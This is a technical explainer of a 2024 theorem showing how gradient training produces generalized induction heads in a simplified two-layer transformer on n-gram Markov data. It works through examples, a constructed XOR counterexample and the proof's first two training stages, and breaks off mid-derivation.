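# Provable training dynamics of induction heads on n-gram Markov data (Chen, Sheen, Wang and Yang, 2024)

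## The prediction task and the network

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, proved that gradient training can turn a small, simplified transformer into a network that predicts by matching patterns in its input. A transformer, the neural network behind large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The theorem covers random sequences in which each token depends on several earlier ones. After training, the network acts as a "generalized induction head", which finds earlier points in the sequence where the relevant preceding tokens match the current ones and averages the tokens that came next.

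### In-context learning and induction heads

Language models can use examples in a prompt to make better predictions without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a model will often supply the French. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two ways of measuring in-context learning: accuracy on a task after a few worked examples, and how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its start. The task in this theorem is closer to what the second measures, since the prompt is one long sequence that becomes easier to predict as it goes on.

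When the sequence so far is A B … A, an induction head predicts B, because B followed A last time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found this mechanism while analysing very small attention-only transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it scores the available positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions hold. The induction circuit needs two heads in successive layers. The first copies each token's predecessor into that token's position, so B's position also records that A came before it. The second head, working at the latest A, gives a high score to any position with A as its stored predecessor, so it attends to B's position and raises B's probability. A single layer cannot do this, because nothing at B's position records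 what preceded it. Elhage and colleagues also tested the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised knowledge of which words tend to follow others could not help, and the heads still attended to the right position.

Olsson and colleagues then proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models too. They followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads form during the same short period when the models' use of context improved sharply. They called their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large ones.

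Later work has narrowed that claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on "function-vector" heads, which carry a compressed representation of the task, while induction heads matter more for the gain from longer context. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in models with about 3 billion parameters. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the training signal for tokens that an induction head could copy, and their model still learned in-context tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Induction heads remain essential on synthetic token sequences, which are closer to this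 theorem's data. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that switching them off reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance.

### The result for one parent

None of this explains why gradient descent should produce such a circuit. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that it does in a restricted setting. In their task, a hidden graph gives each position at most one "parent", an earlier position whose token its own token depends on. The graph is the same for every sequence, but the probabilities linking parent to child change from one sequence to the next. They trained the first attention layer of a reduced two-layer transformer, then the second. After training, every position that has a parent puts at least $1-O(1/T)$ of its first-layer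 attention on that parent, where $T$ is the sequence length, and the loss approaches its minimum as $T$ grows. If each token's parent is the token before it, the trained network is an induction head that looks up all earlier occurrences of the current token and outputs how often each possible token came next.

In the proof, the first layer's gradient toward a token's true parent equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, which measures how far they are from being independent. A more distant ancestor can influence the token only through the parent, and information cannot increase along such a chain, so the gradient toward any other position is smaller.

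The argument does not cover tokens with several parents. For this case, Nichani and colleagues built a network by hand with one first-layer head for each parent, and showed experimentally that trained transformers learn the same arrangement. They left the training dynamics as an open problem. The difficulty is that heads that start out identical receive identical gradients, so something must break this symmetry for them to attend to different parents.

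Chen and colleagues study the case where a token can have several parents. They describe the one-parent theory as a special case of their own, which is true for ordinary Markov chains but not in general. The earlier theorem allows irregular graphs, such as one where every second token depends on its predecessor and the rest depend on nothing. In the newer setting, the parents must be at the same distances from every token. The two results therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

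### The data

The sequences come from what Chen and colleagues call an n-gram Markov chain, in which each token depends on $n$ earlier tokens at fixed distances. Elsewhere "n-gram" usually means $n-1$ tokens of context, so their 1-gram chain is what most people would call a bigram model. The distances make up the parent set, $\mathrm{pa}=\{-r_1,\dots,-r_n\}$ with $r_1<\dots<r_n$, and need not be consecutive. With $\mathrm{pa}=\{-1,-4\}$, for example, each token depends on the one just before it and the one four places back, and given those two, it is independent of all other earlier tokens.

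The other ingredient is the transition kernel $\pi$, the table of probabilities for the next token given its parents. With a vocabulary of $d$ tokens the table has $d^n$ rows, one for each combination of parent tokens. Two parents and three tokens make nine rows of three probabilities each. Generating one training example takes three steps:

1. Draw the first $r_n$ tokens from a starting distribution, so that every later token has a full set of parents.
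2. Draw a fresh kernel $\pi$ from a fixed distribution $\mathcal P$ over kernels.
3. Draw each following token, up to $x_{L+1}$, from the row of $\pi$ that its parents select.

The network receives $x_1,\dots,x_L$ and must predict $x_{L+1}$. Neither the kernel nor the parent set is part of its input. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\big(f(x_{L+1}\mid x_{1:L})+\epsilon\big)\big],$$

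where $f$ is the probability that the network assigns to the token that actually came next. The small constant $\epsilon$, which the theorem sets to $L^{-1/2}$, keeps the loss finite. This network can only predict tokens that it finds in the prompt, and without $\epsilon$ a new token would cost an infinite penalty. With $\epsilon=0$, minimising the loss amounts to bringing the network's output as close as possible to the true row of $\pi$, with closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

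The expectation runs over all kernels and all sequences, so training in the theorem uses the exact average, as if from unlimited fresh data, and cannot overfit a finite training set. Real language models train on every position of a text, while the loss here uses only the last. Chen and colleagues sketch an argument that their analysis extends to the loss over every position. They also drop a simplification from the earlier proof by Nichani and colleagues, who redrew the last token of the prompt uniformly at random.

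Because the kernel changes with every sequence, memorising one does not work. In a toy case with two tokens, 0 and 1, the only parent is the preceding token. Half of all sequences repeat the last token with probability 0.9, and the other half switch with probability 0.9. A network that stores a single table can do no better than give each token probability 0.5, for an average loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Knowing the right kernel would reduce the loss to about 0.33, and the kernel can be inferred from the prompt with near certainty. In the sequence 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0, six of the seven steps are switches, which makes the switching kernel $9^5$, or 59,049, times as likely as the repeating one.

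The possible kernels form a continuum, so the network has to estimate the relevant probabilities from the prompt rather than choose from a short list of kernels. Its weights can usefully store only what stays the same across prompts, namely which distances back are worth comparing.

### The network, layer by layer

**Tokens.** Each token is represented by a one-hot vector with $d$ entries, one equal to 1 and the rest 0. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, and all the matching in the network relies on this fact. A zero vector at position $L+1$ marks where the prediction goes.

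**First attention layer.** This layer has $H$ heads working in parallel. Their scores ignore the tokens altogether and depend only on how far back a position lies, an arrangement called relative positional embedding (RPE). Head $h$ has $M$ trainable scores, $w^{(h)}_{-1},\dots,w^{(h)}_{-M}$, one for each of the $M$ preceding positions that make up its window. Its output at position $l$ is

$$v_l^{(h)}=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sigma^{(h)}_{-k}\,x_{l-k},\qquad \sigma^{(h)}_{-k}=\frac{\exp\big(w^{(h)}_{-k}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\big(w^{(h)}_{-j}\big)}.$$

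With $M=3$ and scores of 3, 0 and 0, a head puts about 91% of its weight on the preceding token and 4.5% on each of the other two. If one score is much larger than the rest, the head copies the token at the corresponding distance. The window must reach past the most distant parent, and the theorem requires at least as many heads as the window has positions, so that each position can have its own head.

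**Feed-forward network.** The feed-forward network (FFN) takes the $H$ head outputs at one position, written together as $v_l$, and maps them to a longer feature vector $\phi(v_l)$. Chen and colleagues define it through the inner product of two such vectors:

$$\langle\phi(v),\phi(v')\rangle=\sum_{|S|\le D}c_S^2\prod_{h\in S}\langle v^{(h)},v'^{(h)}\rangle.$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of at most $D$ heads, including the empty set, and each set has one trainable weight $c_S$. If every head copies a single token, the product for $S=\{1,2\}$ is 1 when head 1 copied the same token at both positions and so did head 2, and 0 otherwise. The inner product is then the sum of $c_S^2$ over the sets on which the two histories match completely. The map $\phi$ that gives this inner product lists, for each $S$, every product of one entry from each head in $S$, multiplied by $c_S$. With three heads,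 three tokens and $D=2$, there are $1+9+27=37$ features but only seven trainable weights.

The network normalizes each feature vector by dividing it by $\sqrt{C_D}$, where $C_D=\sum_{|S|\le D}c_S^2$, to get $u_l=\phi(v_l)/\sqrt{C_D}$. If every head copies one token, $u_l$ has length one, much as it would under ordinary layer normalization. Doubling every $c_S$ leaves $u_l$ unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Each set $S$ has a share $p_S=c_S^2/C_D$, and the shares sum to one.

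**Second attention layer.** A single head compares the features at the empty slot with those at each earlier position. The similarity is $s_l=\langle u_l,u_{L+1}\rangle$, and the output is

$$y=\sum_{l=M+1}^{L}\frac{\exp(a\,s_l)}{\sum_{k=M+1}^{L}\exp(a\,s_k)}\;x_l.$$

This is a weighted vote among tokens already in the prompt. The one trainable number $a$ sets how strongly the vote favours positions with similar histories. The sum leaves out the first $M$ positions, whose windows are incomplete, only to simplify the proof, though the experiments include them.

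As an example of how the layers work together, let the prompt be A B C A B A A B, with $M=H=3$ and $D=2$. Suppose that head $h$ copies the token $h$ places back and that all seven sets have equal shares. The history at the empty slot is B A A, nearest token first.

| Position | Token | History, nearest first | Heads that match | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C B A | 3 | 2/7 |
| 5 | B | A C B | none | 1/7 |
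| 6 | A | B A C | 1 and 2 | 4/7 |
| 7 | A | A B A | 3 | 2/7 |
| 8 | B | A A B | 2 | 2/7 |

Every similarity includes 1/7 from the empty set, which always counts as a match. With $a=0$, the similarities have no effect, and the network outputs the unweighted frequencies, 60% A and 40% B. With $a=7$, position 6 receives 69% of the weight, and the prediction becomes 87% A and 13% B. Token C gets no probability because it occurs only at position 3.

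### What training can change, and what it cannot

The trainable parameters are the $H\times M$ positional scores, one weight $c_S$ for each set of at most $D$ heads, and the scalar $a$. The example has $9+7+1=17$ parameters, and this number does not grow with the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues train each of the three groups in a separate stage.

In a standard transformer, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, tokens pass through a learned embedding, each layer adds its output to a shared running total called the residual stream, attention heads use trained query, key and value matrices, and a learned unembedding converts the result into predictions. The much simpler network studied here has no learned embeddings. Its first layer has no query, key or value matrices, so it cannot choose where to attend based on what a token is. This matters little on this data, where the parents always sit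 at the same distances, but in ordinary text the relevant word may be anywhere.

Because the tokens are one-hot vectors, any two different tokens are equally dissimilar, so the network can detect only exact repeats. Olsson and colleagues used a looser notion of matching for large models, in which heads match a word to a similar word or to its translation.

The second layer has only the single number $a$ because Chen and colleagues build in the direction that rewards identical tokens. This is a milder restriction than it may seem, since Nichani and colleagues trained a full matrix there and showed that, under symmetry assumptions on the kernels, its gradient always points in that direction.

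The FFN departs further from a standard transformer, where this layer is a multilayer perceptron, a general-purpose stack of artificial neurons that would have to learn to compute products of head outputs. Here every product is available from the start, and training only has to weight them. Chen and colleagues point out that a large enough perceptron could represent the same features, but leave open whether it would learn them in training.

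Finally, the network is a disentangled transformer, which keeps the outputs of different layers side by side instead of adding them together. Nichani and colleagues proved that, for attention-only networks, this form can compute exactly what the standard form can. Their result covers only what the weights can express, and gradient descent may take a different path when the same function has different parameters. In an experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a version with query, key and value matrices restored to the first layer, but their theorem does not cover it.

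## What the trained network computes

After training, the network approximates a rule that Chen and colleagues call the generalized induction head (GIH). Under this rule, two histories match if they have the same tokens at certain distances back, even if their other tokens differ. Training determines these distances, which form the information set $S^*$, and they stay the same for every prompt.

### The rule

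Let $X_{l-S}$ stand for the tokens that lie at the distances in $S$ before position $l$. If $S=\{1,2\}$, these are the two tokens just before $l$. The rule first counts the earlier positions whose history matches the current one,

$$N=\sum_{l=M+1}^{L}\mathbb 1\big(X_{l-S^*}=X_{L+1-S^*}\big),$$

where $\mathbb 1(\cdot)$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It then outputs

$$y^*=\begin{cases}\dfrac1N\displaystyle\sum_{l=M+1}^{L}x_l\,\mathbb 1\big(X_{l-S^*}=X_{L+1-S^*}\big)&\text{if }N\ge1,\\[2ex]\dfrac1{L-M}\displaystyle\sum_{l=M+1}^{L}x_l&\text{if }N=0.\end{cases}$$

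The tokens are one-hot vectors, so each average is a list of proportions. If no earlier history matches, the rule uses each token's overall frequency in the prompt.

With $S^*=\{1\}$, the GIH is the induction head of Nichani and colleagues. With $S^*=\{1,\dots,k\}$, it is what *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) calls the conditional k-gram model, which counts the tokens that followed earlier exact copies of the last $k$ tokens. The GIH can also match on non-consecutive distances, such as $\{1,4\}$.

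Adding three tokens to the end of the earlier example gives the prompt A B C A B A A B C A B. Let $M=3$ and $S^*=\{1,2\}$. The last two tokens are A B, so the rule averages the tokens that came after A B. The last column of the table gives the network's attention when its second-layer weight $a$ is 3.

| Position | Token | Two tokens before it | Match | Attention at $a=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B C | no | 2.2% |
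| 5 | B | C A | no | 2.2% |
| 6 | A | A B | yes | 43.5% |
| 7 | A | B A | no | 2.2% |
| 8 | B | A A | no | 2.2% |
| 9 | C | A B | yes | 43.5% |
| 10 | A | B C | no | 2.2% |
| 11 | B | C A | no | 2.2% |

Two of the eight usable positions match, one holding A and the other C, so the GIH outputs 50% A and 50% C. The C at position 3 also follows A B, but it is too close to the start to have a full window.

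### How the layers carry it out

Chen and colleagues first choose weights by hand so that the network follows this rule. Head $h$ of the first layer copies the token $h$ places back. In the example, heads 1 and 2 copy the relevant history. Head 3 also copies a token, but nothing later in the network uses it.

A transformer can also store a history without a separate head for each distance. *What One Cannot, Two Can* describes a head that takes a weighted sum of the last $k$ tokens, with weights proportional to powers of 3, so that different histories always give different sums. This construction shows what a transformer's weights can express, but the paper's proof about training covers only chains where each token depends on just the previous one.

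The FFN then gives $S^*$ a weight $c_{S^*}$ of 1 and every other set a weight of 0, so the similarity between two positions is a single product over the heads in $S^*$. This product is 1 for a full match and 0 otherwise. A partly matching history therefore has the same similarity as an unrelated one, whereas it had a higher similarity in the previous section's example, where all seven sets had equal shares.

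The second attention layer gives each matching position a weight of $e^a$ and every other position a weight of 1, before it rescales the weights to sum to one. At $a=3$, the two matches together hold $2e^3/(2e^3+6)$, or 87%, of the attention. The output is 50% A, 43.5% C and 6.5% B. More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the usable positions match, the network outputs the blend

$$r\times(\text{overall frequencies})+(1-r)\times(\text{frequencies after a match}),\qquad r=\frac{1}{1+f(e^a-1)}.$$

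Chen and colleagues derive the same blend in their proof, with long-run probabilities in place of counts. Here $f=1/4$ and $r\approx0.17$. A rarer history makes $f$ smaller and moves the output towards the overall frequencies. With no match, $r=1$. The network needs no separate mechanism for this fallback, because attention over equally dissimilar positions is a plain average.

Trained weights only come close to this ideal. If heads 1 and 2 each put 99% of their attention on the right distance, and $S^*$ has 99% of the FFN's total share, then every similarity is within 0.05 of the ideal 0 or 1, by a bound in the proof. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the trained network's probabilities differ from the GIH's by a total of at most order $L^{-1/8}$. The prompt must become 100 million times longer to cut this bound tenfold.

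Partial matches can be useful when exact ones are rare. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, 2026) study a similar circuit whose second layer adds the scores for each matching distance instead of multiplying them. In the example, their circuit would give position 8 an intermediate weight, because it has the right token two places back but the wrong one just before it. They trained transformers on chains with five tokens and two parents, and found attention spread over partial as well as exact matches. On short sequences, this smoothing predicted better than counting only exact matches. They also showed that a special token at the start of the prompt can give every token in the vocabulary a small probability, even those missing from the prompt.

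### The score that selects the distances

Among all sets of at most $D$ distances, $S^*$ is the one with the highest modified chi-squared mutual information:

$$\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S)=\mathbb E\left[\left(\sum_{e}\frac{\mu^\pi(z=e\mid Z_{-S})^2}{\mu^\pi(z=e)}-1\right)\mu^\pi(Z_{-S})\right].$$

Here $z$ is a token, $Z_{-S}$ is its history, meaning the earlier tokens at the distances in $S$, and $\mu^\pi$ gives the long-run frequencies of tokens and histories under the kernel $\pi$. The expectation is over kernels and the histories each one produces.

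The factor in large brackets measures how far the history shifts the probabilities of the next token, and is zero if the history doesn't change them. For a vocabulary of two equally common tokens, a history that makes one of them 90% likely gives a factor of $2(0.9^2+0.1^2)-1=0.64$. The factor's average over histories is the standard chi-squared mutual information, $I_{\chi^2}(S)$.

The second factor, $\mu^\pi(Z_{-S})$, is the frequency of the history. Its average is the probability that two independently chosen positions have the same history on $S$. The GIH needs such matches to make a prediction. Longer histories recur less often, so this factor penalises large sets.

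$S^*$ therefore never contains all the parents plus extra positions. Extra positions add no information once the parents are known, so the standard measure would be the same for the parent set and any larger set containing it. The second factor breaks the tie in favour of the parents alone.

The penalty takes a simple form when all $d^{|S|}$ possible histories on $S$ are equally common, where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary and $|S|$ is the number of distances in $S$. The second factor is then always $d^{-|S|}$, and

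$$\log\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S)=\log I_{\chi^2}(S)-|S|\log d.$$

Each additional distance has to multiply the information by more than $d$ to be worth including.

### A chain whose parents lose

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $S^*$ may leave out some parents or include informative tokens that are not parents. They give no example, but their formula makes it easy to construct one with binary tokens. In half the sequences, each token is the XOR of the previous two (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). In the other half, it is the XNOR (the reverse). Noise then flips each new token with probability $q$. The parent set is $\{1,2\}$, and the window is $M=3$.

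The token three places back is not a parent, but it is informative. Write $\oplus$ for XOR, let $c$ be 0 in an XOR sequence and 1 in an XNOR sequence, and let $e_l$ be 1 if noise flips token $l$. Then

$$x_l=x_{l-1}\oplus x_{l-2}\oplus c\oplus e_l.$$

The same equation gives $x_{l-1}=x_{l-2}\oplus x_{l-3}\oplus c\oplus e_{l-1}$. Substituting this into the first line makes $x_{l-2}$ and $c$ each appear twice, and anything XORed with itself is 0. What remains is

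$$x_l=x_{l-3}\oplus e_{l-1}\oplus e_l.$$

Each token therefore equals the token three places back unless exactly one of the last two steps had a noise flip, which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. By contrast, either parent alone gives no information about the token.

| Set | Information | Chance that two histories match | Score at $q=0.2$ | Score at $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$, the parents | $(1-2q)^2$ | 1/4 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
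| $\{3\}$ | $(1-2q)^4$ | 1/2 | 0.065 | 0.205 |
| $\{1,3\}$ or $\{2,3\}$ | $(1-2q)^4$ | 1/4 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| $\{1\}$ or $\{2\}$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The parent set scores highest at $q=0.2$, but at $q=0.1$ the set $\{3\}$ does, and it contains no parent. The parents are always more informative than $\{3\}$, but a single binary token recurs twice as often as a pair, and this outweighs the difference in information when $q$ is below about 0.146. Less noise makes the wrong choice more likely because it makes the copy three places back nearly as informative as the parents.

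The example meets the theorem's conditions on the data because every token has probability at least $q$ after any history and the window reaches past the parents. So with suitable starting weights and long enough sequences, training at $q=0.1$ provably produces a network that matches on $\{3\}$.

### When the parents are sure to win

Chen and colleagues identify two cases in which $S^*$ is the parent set, both for chains with equally common histories. If each token has only one parent, that parent has the most information, and no non-empty set has a smaller penalty. If the number of parents $n$ is known, one can restrict the FFN to sets of exactly $n$ distances. These sets all have the same penalty, so $S^*$ is the most informative one.

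They add that in such chains $S^*$ never has more than $n$ members. A larger set cannot be more informative than the parents, and its penalty is bigger. By this argument, setting $D$ above $n$ has no benefit.

These arguments need a stronger uniformity assumption than the paper suggests. Chen and colleagues assume that all blocks of $r_n$ tokens are equally common, where $r_n$ is the distance to the furthest parent. They then state that the same must hold for blocks of every other length. This is wrong for longer blocks, because a block that contains a token and all its parents is uniformly distributed only if the token does not depend on them.

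The XOR chain shows that the gap matters. All pairs of neighbouring tokens are equally common in it, as the assumption requires. With a window of at least 6, a set size fixed at two, and $q=0.05$, the parents score 0.20 but $\{3,6\}$ scores 0.27. The tokens three and six places back usually agree, so two of their four possible histories make up most of the data, and matches are more frequent than the penalty formula assumes. The guarantee for a known $n$ therefore fails here, and the limit on the size of $S^*$ depends on the same formula. The one-parent guarantee still holds, because a history can't be more common than any one of its tokens, each of which has frequency $1/d$.

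### Why a longer prompt does not help

The score does not depend on the prompt length $L$, so at $q=0.1$ the network matches on $\{3\}$ however long the prompt is. Its best guess is right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for a guess based on both parents, and its average loss levels off at about 0.47 instead of 0.33. A prompt of 100 tokens contains each pair of parent tokens about 25 times. With 25 examples, the chance that the likelier next token appears in fewer than half of them is less than one in a million, so using the smaller set avoids little estimation error.

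Longer training sequences do not help either, because they make the selection of $\{3\}$ more certain. The theorem's guarantee that training finds $S^*$ holds only if the sequence length $L$ is large enough relative to the information gap, which is the difference between the two highest scores.

Chen and colleagues describe the score as a balance between information and model complexity. They point out that a larger set allows more accurate predictions when $L$ is large, but that its exact matches may be too rare when $L$ is small. The penalty can be sensible with a large vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, all pairs are equally common, and two parents almost completely determine the next token. The pair then scores about 0.0001. If the next token copies one of those parents 2% of the time and otherwise looks random given that parent alone, that parent scores higher by itself,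 at 0.0004. In a prompt of a million tokens, the single parent is the better choice, because any given pair has only about a 1% chance of turning up.

In a prompt of ten billion tokens, each pair would appear about 100 times and the two parents would predict almost perfectly, but the scores would still be 0.0001 and 0.0004 because they don't depend on prompt length. If the score truly balanced information against estimation error, it would increasingly favour larger sets as the prompt grew. The theorem also assumes prompts long enough for every combination of parent tokens to recur often, and in such prompts the penalty is least needed because estimation error is small.

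The trained network also cannot correct the choice of $S^*$ when given a new prompt, because $S^*$ is stored in its weights. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies transformers that instead select the causal structure in context.

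## The three training stages and their proof

Chen and colleagues prove that the score that selects $S^*$ governs training. The score is not in the training loss, but it appears in the gradient. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which every weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. They split training into three stages, mainly to keep the analysis tractable.

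| Stage | Weights that change | Weights that stay fixed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | FFN weights $c_S$ | positional scores, $a$ | $S^*$ holds almost the whole share |
| II | positional scores $w^{(h)}$ | $c_S$, $a$ | each head in $S^*$ copies one token |
| III | second-layer weight $a$ | $c_S$, $w^{(h)}$ | attention shifts to matching histories |

### What the theorem assumes

The first of two conditions on the data is that every token must have at least some fixed probability after every combination of parents, $\pi(x\mid X_{\mathrm{pa}})\ge\gamma>0$, for every kernel that $\mathcal P$ can produce. The gradient divides by token frequencies, which this condition keeps away from zero. The condition also gives every history on a set $S$ a frequency of at least $\gamma^{|S|}$, so a long enough prompt will contain matches for that history.

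Second, the influence of the chain's past tokens must fade quickly enough. Chen and colleagues treat each block of $r_n$ consecutive tokens as one state and collect the probabilities of moving between blocks in a matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, and they require all the others to have an absolute value of at most $\lambda<1$. The difference $1-\lambda$ is called the spectral gap. A block's influence on the token $k$ steps later shrinks roughly like $\lambda^k$, so with $\lambda=0.9$ it falls to about 1% after 44 tokens. This decay matters because the proof replaces averages over one prompt with the chain's long-run averages. A positive $\gamma$ already guarantees some gap, but a smaller gap requires a longer prompt.

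The starting weights must also meet two conditions. Head $h$ has to favour the token $h$ places back over every other by a margin, $w^{(h)}_{-h}\ge w^{(h)}_{-j}+\Delta w$ for all $j\ne h$, where

$$\Delta w\;\ge\;\log(M-1)-\log\left[\left(1+\frac{\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2}}{14\,\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S^*)}\right)^{\frac1{2H}}-1\right]$$

and $\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2}$ is the information gap. The margin makes each head a good enough copier for the FFN to detect which distances are informative. A smaller information gap requires a larger margin, and if two sets tied for the highest score, the margin would have to be infinite.

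The proof relies heavily on this assumption, which gives each head its own distance before training starts. Chen and colleagues therefore avoid a question that Nichani and colleagues had left open, which is how heads that start out identical come to attend to different parents. Training still has to select the useful heads and sharpen them, but it does not have to divide the distances among them.

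The other starting condition is $0<a(0)\le O(L^{-3/2})$. When $a$ is this small, the second layer attends almost equally to every position, which makes its output easy to describe. The exponent comes from a bound on the error caused by slightly unequal attention, which changes the relevant part of the gradient by at most order $ad/\epsilon^2$, or $adL$ since $\epsilon=L^{-1/2}$. When $a$ is of order $L^{-3/2}$, this bound is of order $dL^{-1/2}$, so it shrinks with $L$ as fast as the random variation in token frequencies between prompts. $a$ must start above zero because the gradients in the first two stages are proportional to it.

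Finally, the prompt length $L$ must be at least of order $1/\big((\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2})^2(1-\lambda)\gamma^{r_n+2}\big)$ for the first two stages, to keep the approximation errors smaller than the information gap. The third stage adds another lower bound on $L$.

### Stage I: the FFN selects a set

The derivation starts with the similarity $s_l$ between the history at position $l$ and the current one. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one prompt, $\alpha_l$ the second layer's attention to position $l$, and $y(x_{L+1})$ the probability that the network gives to the token that actually comes next. Leaving out the small constant $\epsilon$,

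$$-\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_l}=a\,\alpha_l\,\kappa_l,\qquad \kappa_l=\frac{\mathbb 1(x_l=x_{L+1})}{y(x_{L+1})}-1.$$

The credit $\kappa_l$ of position $l$ is positive if the position holds the right token and $-1$ otherwise. Gradient flow therefore increases the similarity of positions that would have helped the prediction and decreases it for the rest.

The FFN weights determine the similarity through $s_l=\sum_S p_S\,m_S(l)$, where $p_S=c_S^2/C_D$ is again the share of set $S$ and $m_S(l)$ is the product over its heads, close to 1 for a match and to 0 otherwise. Differentiating gives

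$$\frac{\partial s_l}{\partial c_S}=\frac{2c_S}{C_D}\big(m_S(l)-s_l\big),$$

and the chain rule then gives the growth rate of each weight:

$$\partial_t\log c_S^2=\frac{4a}{C_D}\,(G_S-F),\qquad G_S=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_l\alpha_l\kappa_l\,m_S(l)\Big],\qquad F=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_l\alpha_l\kappa_l\,s_l\Big].$$

$G_S$ is the total credit of the positions that match on $S$. $F$ is the same for every set, so it doesn't affect which set grows fastest.

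The sum $C_D$ stays constant throughout the stage. Since $s_l$ is the average of the $m_S(l)$ weighted by the shares, $F$ is the average of the $G_S$, also weighted by the shares, and the gains and losses in $c_S^2$ cancel. This follows from the normalization, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter and so the gradient has no component that scales them all up or down together.

Three approximations turn $G_S$ into the score:

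1. Because $a$ is tiny, $\alpha_l\approx1/(L-M)$, and the network's output is close to the overall token frequencies in the prompt.
2. Because the prompt is long and the chain forgets its past, those frequencies are close to the long-run frequencies $\mu^\pi$.
3. Most positions are far from the end of the prompt, so the token and history at $l$ are almost independent of those at $L+1$.

One can therefore replace the two positions with independent draws from the chain's long-run distribution, a token $z$ with history $Z$ and a token $x$ with history $X$:

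$$G_S\approx\mathbb E\left[\mathbb 1(X_{-S}=Z_{-S})\left(\frac{\mathbb 1(x=z)}{\mu^\pi(z)}-1\right)\right].$$

Given $Z_{-S}$, the other draw has the same history with probability $\mu^\pi(Z_{-S})$. If it does, both tokens follow the distribution $\mu^\pi(\cdot\mid Z_{-S})$, and the average of $\mathbb 1(x=z)/\mu^\pi(z)$ is $\sum_e\mu^\pi(e\mid Z_{-S})^2/\mu^\pi(e)$. Putting these together gives exactly $\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S)$, so

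$$\partial_t\log c_S^2\approx\frac{4a}{C_D}\,\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S)-(\text{a term common to all }S).$$

The XOR chain at $q=0.2$ gives a quick check. Two positions have the same pair of parent tokens a quarter of the time. When they do, their next tokens agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. An agreement contributes $1/0.5-1=1$ and a disagreement contributes $-1$, so the average is 0.36. Multiplying by the one-quarter chance that the parents match gives the parent set a score of 0.09.

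The derivation also shows why the penalty on large sets doesn't shrink as prompts get longer. The penalty reflects how fast a set's weight grows in training, and a history with few matching positions contributes little to the gradient, even if it predicts the next token well.

Subtracting the growth rates of two sets removes the common term:

$$\partial_t\log\frac{c_{S^*}^2}{c_S^2}\approx\frac{4a}{C_D}\big(\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S^*)-\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S)\big)\ge\frac{4a}{C_D}\,\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2}.$$

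The ratio of $S^*$ to every rival thus grows exponentially. After accounting for the approximation errors, Chen and colleagues obtain the bound

$$1-p_{S^*}(t)\le\big(1-p_{S^*}(0)\big)\exp\left(-\frac{a(0)\,p_{S^*}(0)\,\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2}}{2C_D}\,t\right).$$

The initial share $p_{S^*}(0)$ must be positive, because a set with $c_S=0$ has zero gradient and never grows. The stage takes time of order $C_D\log L/(a(0)\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2})$, after which the other sets' combined share is at most $1/L$.

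In the XOR chain at $q=0.2$, the closest competitor to the parent set $\{1,2\}$ is $\{3\}$. If all seven sets start with equal shares and the heads copy perfectly, the shares of the other five are close to zero by the time the share of $\{1,2\}$ is 100 times that of $\{3\}$. Imperfect heads blur the differences between sets, because $m_S(l)$ then includes comparisons at the wrong distances. The margin $\Delta w$ keeps this error smaller than the information gap, so it cannot change which set ends up dominating.

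### Stage II: the selected heads sharpen

With almost all of the share on $S^*$, the similarity is close to a single product over the heads in $S^*$. The positional scores now change while the FFN stays fixed. Let $g_i$ measure how much head $h$ would improve the prediction by attending to the token $i$ places back. Differentiating through the softmax gives

$$\partial_t w^{(h)}_{-i}=a\,\sigma^{(h)}_{-i}\Big(g_i-\sum_j\sigma^{(h)}_{-j}g_j\Big).$$

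A distance's score increases if the distance is more useful than the head's current average. The proof therefore has to show that head $h$'s own distance is the most useful one.

For its own distance, the same argument as in Stage I gives $g_h\approx2\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S^*)$. The factor of 2 arises because the head's weights affect both histories in the comparison, the earlier one and the current one. Now suppose that some attention moves to another distance $i$. The network then partly compares the token $i$ places back in one history with the token $h$ places back in the other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a crossed comparison is worth at most the average of the two consistent ones, so up to a small error

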